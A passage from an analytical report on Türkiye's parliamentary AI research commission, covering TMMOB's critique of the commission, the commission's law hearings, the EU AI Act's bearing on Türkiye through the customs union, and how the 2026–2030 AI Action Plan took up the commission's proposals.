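TMMOB also thinks the number of new institutions verges on chaos. It would make the Digital Talent Office a function of the AI authority and asks why the disaster centre couldn't be a unit of AFAD, the existing disaster agency. Both suggestions seem sensible. Its general preference for one institution with specialised units is harder to accept, because the same authority might have to promote Turkish AI, certify it and investigate its failures. A body that has promoted a product has a reason to judge it leniently. An ethics council would also be more useful if it were independent of the authority.

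TMMOB's criticism about the authority's powers is more serious. It could not find in the report what the authority would be able to do, what sanctions it could impose on other institutions, which ministries would be responsible under the planned law, or how institutions would share data. Much of the rest of the report depends on these details. Certification, for example, has little effect unless somebody can refuse a certificate and the refusal keeps the product off the market or out of public purchasing. The report seems to have left the members' disagreement from May unresolved.

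### Power, cables and data centres

The commission mentions new data centres several times. TMMOB objects that the commission doesn't explain where their electricity and internet connections would come from, or what rules would govern their energy use and environmental damage. TMMOB wants regulations on environmental impact assessment and penalties for data centres that threaten nature.

TMMOB's main figure is for fibre-optic cable. Türkiye had almost 605,000 kilometres of it, according to BTK's activity report for 2024, but TMMOB cites unnamed experts who think the country needs at least 4 million. By that estimate, Türkiye has about 15 per cent of what it needs. TMMOB concludes that the commission's goals are plainly unrealistic.

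That conclusion goes too far. A national fibre network matters for bringing AI services to homes, schools and small firms, but a company can train a model in one well-connected building. Electricity and chips are the harder limits on training. TMMOB's argument about chips is stronger, as it notes that Türkiye has no semiconductor production and that a chip industry would need very large investment. The commission lists gaps in digital infrastructure among the country's weaknesses, but TMMOB says it sets no target or budget for closing them.

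### Work, values and the market

TMMOB argues that the commission treats workers as a secondary concern. TMMOB expects AI to let fewer people do the same work in engineering, architecture, planning and computing, which would reduce employment, push down wages and make jobs less secure. It also finds no rules on the pay and conditions of people who produce and label AI training data.

The recommendations TMMOB discusses fit this description fairly well. They treat people mainly as a supply of talent to train at home or attract back from abroad. TMMOB flatly rejects even the new occupation the commission proposes, prompt engineering. It regards writing instructions for an AI system as a task within other jobs, not a profession.

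How much the neglect matters depends on what happens to employment, and neither side has good evidence on that. TMMOB doesn't estimate job losses. Implement Consulting Group expects unemployment to stay the same because new jobs will replace the automated ones, but it made that forecast in May 2024, early in the technology's development. Because the commission accepted such an optimistic estimate of growth, it had even more reason to plan for the possibility that new jobs would not replace the lost ones.

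TMMOB warns that automated decisions in public services could reduce officials' discretion and make it harder for citizens to appeal. It wants a person to make the final decision in every case, which would rule out automating even trivial approvals. A right to have a person review any refusal would address most of the concern while still allowing such approvals to be automated.

Recommendation 4 refers to "national values". TMMOB argues that AI should be neutral and rejects imposing this concept on it as biased, proposing universal rights and the protection of nature instead. But those are values too, and no developer can train a useful model without choosing what it should do. The better question for the commission is who would decide what counts as a national value, and whether a company could challenge the decision.

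TMMOB also calls the commission's approach market-driven. It wants public bodies to build AI tools that citizens can use for free, and fears that badly monitored subsidies could produce worthless projects or enrich firms close to the government. It asks for regular public reports on who receives the money, which would cost little and help whichever party is in power. It also says the commission never mentions free software. If so, this would be a surprising omission from an 860-page report, because models that anyone may download and run are one of the few quick ways to reduce the dependence on foreign companies that worries the commission.

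### TMMOB's own interest

TMMOB opens its critique by asking for the law to recognise it as a body that sets standards for all kinds of AI products, checks whether they comply and approves them. It also wants a direct role in writing the rules, authority over the data sets that developers use, and a place as independent auditor of AI in public institutions. The relevant chamber would oversee and approve any system in its own field.

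TMMOB has a reasonable case, because its members design and operate AI systems, some of which affect the safety of buildings and machines, and its chambers have experience of professional inspection. But the chambers would have a conflict of interest, since they would be auditing their own members' work. TMMOB would also be writing the standards it enforced. It complains that there are too many institutions, yet it asks for many new approvals and does not estimate what they would cost a small company.

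This doesn't make its criticism of the report wrong, since the missing data and undefined powers are defects no matter who points them out. Its own interest matters more when it proposes remedies, which usually give TMMOB a larger role.

### Dönmez's statement of September 2026

Dönmez returned to the report in a written statement on 15 September 2026, after warnings from AI company executives. He did not mention TMMOB. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *TBMM Yapay Zeka Araştırma Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez'den "yapay zeka" değerlendirmesi*, he argued that safety was no longer a theoretical matter, because AI agents can act with limited human supervision, AI is entering critical processes and the risk of misuse is growing. He asked whether humanity's ability to manage and supervise the technology was developing as fast as the technology itself.

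This is closer to the fear of losing control than the dangers in the executive summary are. Dönmez nevertheless presented it as the report's basic approach, which he described as strengthening security, law, ethics and supervision at the same pace as AI develops. He said he aimed to build a safe system with Türkiye in control, not to slow technology down.

Haberler's *TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez* (2026) connects the statement with the recommendations for a National AI Security Strategy and an AI authority to coordinate the work. An authority that only coordinates could not stop a dangerous system from going into use. Dönmez favoured regulation in the right place, at the right time and in the right measure, a position that almost anyone, including TMMOB, could accept.

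## Has the commission's work shaped Turkish AI law and policy?

The commission has had little visible effect on legislation. Türkiye still had no general AI law in September 2026, sixteen months after the hearings ended. It is easier to argue that the commission influenced government policy, because the minister in charge of the AI Action Plan 2026–2030 names the commission's report among his sources. But most of the overlap between the plan and the report has other plausible explanations.

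### The bill and the "laws in preparation"

At the commission's session on law on 8 April 2025, Osman Gazi Güçlütürk, who teaches technology law at Galatasaray University, described a private member's AI bill as very short and something like a weak copy of a summary of the EU AI Act. According to parliament's minutes, people abroad had taken the bill for an official Turkish initiative, and he and others had to explain that parliament had done no organised work on it.

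He was evidently talking about the bill of June 2024. Its top fine was 35 million lira or 7 per cent of annual turnover. The EU's top fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent, so whoever drafted the bill seems to have kept the number and changed the currency. At the exchange rate of the time, the fixed sum was worth about one thirty-fifth of the European one. The bill is older than the commission, so it can't have come from its work. No later bill had become a general AI law by September 2026.

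One of the two laws mentioned in the report's summary may be a Turkish counterpart to the EU Act. Güçlütürk said at the April session that the Digital Transformation Office and the Industry and Technology Ministry were already working on one. The other could be a framework law of general principles, which he discussed with Dönmez that afternoon, but only as an option.

### What the EU AI Act requires

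The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices, are legal, but their makers must first test and document them and make human oversight possible. Companies must disclose when they use chatbots or deepfakes. The Act adds no duties for most other systems, though it has separate rules for general-purpose models. A Turkish company falls under the Act when it puts a system on the EU market or when someone in the EU uses its system's output, even if the company has no office there.

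### The law session of 8 April 2025

Servet Gül, a judge who runs the Justice Ministry's IT directorate, spoke first. His AI unit dates from 2020 and has 11 technical staff. Seven of the nine projects he presented were in use nationwide. One sorts 40,000 documents a day. Another picks the appeal chamber that should hear a civil case. It is right about 80 per cent of the time, whereas people had picked the wrong chamber up to 60 per cent of the time. No system yet suggested a decision to a judge. The ministry hoped to have tools within five years that would support judges while leaving every decision to them.

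Gül told Dönmez that Türkiye definitely needed to regulate AI. He wanted ethical rules to set the limits first, and then a review of other laws. His directorate also coordinates the working group on law and ethics under the National AI Strategy. In the strategy's final year, the group was still writing the ethics guide that the strategy had promised.

He also described a project in which the Justice Ministry was giving crime data to the Family Ministry, which wanted to estimate the risk of domestic violence and drug offences by neighbourhood, building or even household. The EU Act bans using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, and it treats several other police uses of AI as high-risk. A Turkish law would have to settle how to classify household scoring. No member asked how a family could learn of its score or challenge it.

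Opposition members criticised the courts themselves. Çakırözer said the problem with Turkish justice was that judges did *not* use AI. He read out a chatbot's answer about the arrest of 301 young people over demonstrations, according to which merely taking part in an unlawful protest was not enough to justify detention. Türkeş Taş asked which constitution the ministry's AI would learn from, when some people rejected the Constitution and others wanted to close the Constitutional Court. Gül replied that civil servants could not discuss politics and that the systems would follow existing laws and case law. This doesn't really answer her question, because a model trained on past judgments will tend to repeat the courts' practices, including any unlawful ones.

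Güçlütürk then reviewed what Turkish law already covers. In February, Yusuf Tancan of the Digital Transformation Office had been unsure who should be held responsible when a self-driving car has an accident. Güçlütürk thought existing law could resolve most such questions once someone looked at the details of the case.

| Subject | What already applies | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The data protection law, which allows AI to process such data under conditions | No rules on children's privacy; the law builds on a European text from 1995 |
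| Medical AI | Product safety law, the medical devices regulation and the doctor's liability for mistakes | No general gap; the answer depends on the case |
| Self-driving cars | Liability for damages under traffic law, even without fault | Criminal law may not reach anyone if the car is fully autonomous |
| Copyright | The copyright law, No. 5846 | No exception for data mining; unclear ownership of AI-made works |
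| Public data | Public bodies may do only what a law authorises | Most have no authority to prepare and share data for AI |

He admitted that fault-based liability is difficult to apply to AI, because it assumes that somebody could have foreseen the harm, and modern AI systems often behave in ways that nobody predicted. He still opposed passing a law for its own sake. He said lawmakers should first identify a problem, then check whether existing rules solve it, and then choose a remedy, which need not be a law. To slow traffic, for example, they can build a speed bump. He also mentioned a Stanford index that ranks Türkiye 31st in AI. A better score is a poor reason to pass a law, but Türkiye's score would jump as soon as it passed any AI law, because one of the index's measures is whether a country has AI legislation.

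Güçlütürk testified and was also one of the commission's rapporteurs. Dönmez announced at the session that Güçlütürk would edit the report's law chapter as well as its main part. The commission's later advice against copying foreign rules closely matches his testimony. He was a sensible choice for the law chapter because he had written a book on the EU Act, but he was also the only academic lawyer to speak that day, and the bar associations were absent.

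The last speaker was Ali Göksu, a lawyer from the legal technology company NewMind. He argued that AI had caused more excitement in law than in any other field because law had become steadily more algorithmic since the time of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. His company had 450 people, 250 of them AI engineers, and no public-sector customers. The contrast with Gül's 11 is worrying for anyone who expects the state to inspect such products. Gül had explained that private firms pay far more and that public bodies hire good engineers away from one another.

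### Should Türkiye copy the EU?

Çelebi told Gül that the EU had a stricter model based on supervision and the United States a more flexible one that favoured development, and asked which the ministry would recommend. Gül answered Çelebi's other questions but not this one.

Güçlütürk thought Türkiye's customs union with the EU limited its choice about whether to adopt rules like those in the EU AI Act. Türkiye is outside the EU, but goods that enter it under the customs union agreement count as having entered the EU market. He described the Act as a product safety law, like those for toys or cars. Without similar rules, Türkiye would have trouble importing the products it covers and sending them on to the EU, and would breach the customs union.

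Dönmez took this to mean that ministries could issue the rules themselves, without parliament. Güçlütürk corrected him. The Act forbids companies to sell certain systems, which restricts their freedom of enterprise, and under Article 13 of the Constitution only a law can do that. Parliament would therefore have to amend the product safety law, No. 7223, or put the bans in a new framework law. This was the strongest argument for an AI law made at the session, although Güçlütürk was otherwise reluctant to legislate.

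His argument is limited because the customs union covers industrial goods but not services. It therefore matters most for AI inside machines, vehicles and medical devices, and much less for online software. He also told members that the Act contained nothing on copyright, but it requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. He argued that Brussels writes its rules to protect its own firms, on the grounds that no European company is large enough to fall under the EU's rules for big online platforms, but the Berlin retailer Zalando is.

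The commission's report argues that Türkiye should write rules for its own needs. TMMOB objects that the EU's rules will bind Turkish exporters anyway. It is right about exporters, because a company that sells a high-risk system in Germany has to meet the EU's requirements whatever Ankara decides. If Turkish rules differ, the company has to meet both sets. But most of the gaps in Güçlütürk's table lie outside the Act, where Türkiye can make its own choices. He wanted Türkiye to adopt EU rules as far as its obligations require, without translating them word for word. If the commission means this, it has little left to dispute with TMMOB, but a general call not to copy EU rules doesn't help exporters.

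The timetable has become less urgent than it looked in April 2025. Güçlütürk told members that most of the Act would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The later date matters more for the customs union because it applies to physical goods. The original date for those products was August 2027, so the proposal would give Türkiye one more year to prepare.

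### The AI Action Plan 2026–2030

According to TBMM's minutes, Dönmez said at the last meeting, in May 2025, that the commission's report would be the basis of a road map for Türkiye's AI policy. The government published its own road map, *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*, in August 2026. In his foreword, Industry and Technology Minister Mehmet Fatih Kacır lists four documents that fed into it: the National AI Strategy, the action plan for 2024–2025, the commission's report and a policy paper from one of the President's advisory councils. He also mentions workshops with almost 500 professionals and more than 2,200 proposals from the public. The foreword is good evidence that the ministry used the commission's report, but it doesn't identify any measures that came from the report.

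The new targets are easier to check than the old ones. The National AI Strategy set a target of 50,000 AI workers, which nobody could count. The government now wants to train 10,000 advanced specialists and 100,000 people who can apply AI in their own professions, and it can at least count how many complete the training. It also promises a public website showing the responsible body, budget and progress for each of the plan's 16 actions. This would address much of TMMOB's criticism of how the state sets targets. But the plan's summary credits the old strategy with strong institutional experience and gives no figures for the targets that strategy met.

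On two other points, the government goes further than TMMOB thought the commission had. It wants one gigawatt of data centre capacity, with at least 60 per cent of the contracted electricity from renewable or nuclear sources, though TMMOB will be less pleased that it also wants faster decisions on environmental permits. It also plans to map the jobs that AI is likely to replace and assess at least a million workers for changing occupation by 2030. Paker and Sarıeroğlu had called for this kind of planning in the hearings, but TMMOB found little on workers in the report itself, so the idea may well have come from elsewhere.

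### What happened to four of the proposals

| Proposal | Position by September 2026 | Likely influence of the commission |
|---|---|---|
| AI authority | Partly adopted, as a council and several existing bodies | Small |
| AI law | Not adopted; the government plans guidance first | Small |
| Permanent parliamentary commission | Apparently not adopted | None visible |
| Data and language programmes | Adopted as plans | Possible, but hard to separate from earlier work |

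The government plans a National AI Council, chaired by the President, to set priorities and settle disputes between institutions over their powers. The Industry and Technology Ministry will provide its secretariat. The Cybersecurity Presidency will coordinate technical safety tests with TÜBİTAK, and high-impact systems will have to undergo them before launch and at major updates. A separate Ethics Board will write guides and pass on complaints, while sector regulators will remain responsible for binding inspections and penalties.

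This provides the coordination that nearly everyone at the hearings wanted, but not the single authority that the commission proposed. It also does nothing to make supervision independent. DEM had warned in October 2024 against a supervisor that answers to one person, and the President will now chair the highest body. The commission probably had little influence on the design. In April 2025, long before the report was finished, Güçlütürk mentioned that the government was already considering giving the Digital Transformation Office's AI work to the cybersecurity body.

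The government wants a national legal framework for AI that takes account of the EU's approach of matching duties to risk. Low-risk applications would need only a checklist and medium-risk ones a short impact assessment. High-impact systems, including those in health, hiring, credit, policing and the courts, would need a longer assessment, a public summary of the model and a technical file for the regulators. The government aims to publish a risk guide within twelve months and apply the assessments to all new high-impact systems in the public sector. The household scoring project would need an assessment if it counts as one of these systems.

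All this is closer to the EU's approach than the commission's advice would suggest. But the targets for this part of the plan include no date for a law, and by Güçlütürk's argument a guide cannot ban a company from selling a product. Until parliament passes a law, the framework is much easier to enforce on ministries than on private firms.

Members of several parties wanted a permanent commission. Only the Assembly can set one up, so its absence from a government plan doesn't show that none exists. But in September 2026 Dönmez was still speaking publicly as chair of the temporary commission, which suggests there was no permanent one by then, since its chair would have been the obvious person to comment.

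The government wants to publish at least 2,000 public data sets in a National Data Library and work with other countries on a shared language model for the Turkic languages. Both plans fit the commission's recommendations, and better access to public data was one of the few requests shared by members of several parties. But the Digital Transformation Office already had an open data project and a public data space, and TÜBİTAK was already building language models, so the commission may have added political support but did not supply the basic ideas.

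Some of the shared ideas may also have started in the government before appearing in the commission's report, since Dönmez had asked the Digital Transformation Office, TÜBİTAK and other public bodies to help write it. A specific measure that nobody in government had proposed before the commission did would be convincing evidence of influence, but none of these four meets that standard.

### Dönmez's statement and the missing debate

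Dönmez did not treat the matter as settled. In the statement of 15 September 2026, about a month after the plan came out, he went through the report's recommendations again and still listed the AI authority and the National AI Security Strategy among the things to be done. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he said that Türkiye had to build the security, legal, ethical and governance infrastructure for AI, and called for strong coordination between the state, companies and universities. He may have been repeating the report for a new audience. But he chaired the commission and belongs to the governing party, so this was a natural occasion to say so if he regarded the President's council as the authority he had asked for.

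The agency's account of the statement mentions no debate on the report in the General Assembly, although the rules of procedure provide for one. In a debate, deputies could publicly ask the government which of the hundred or so recommendations it accepts, and why it chose a council over an authority.
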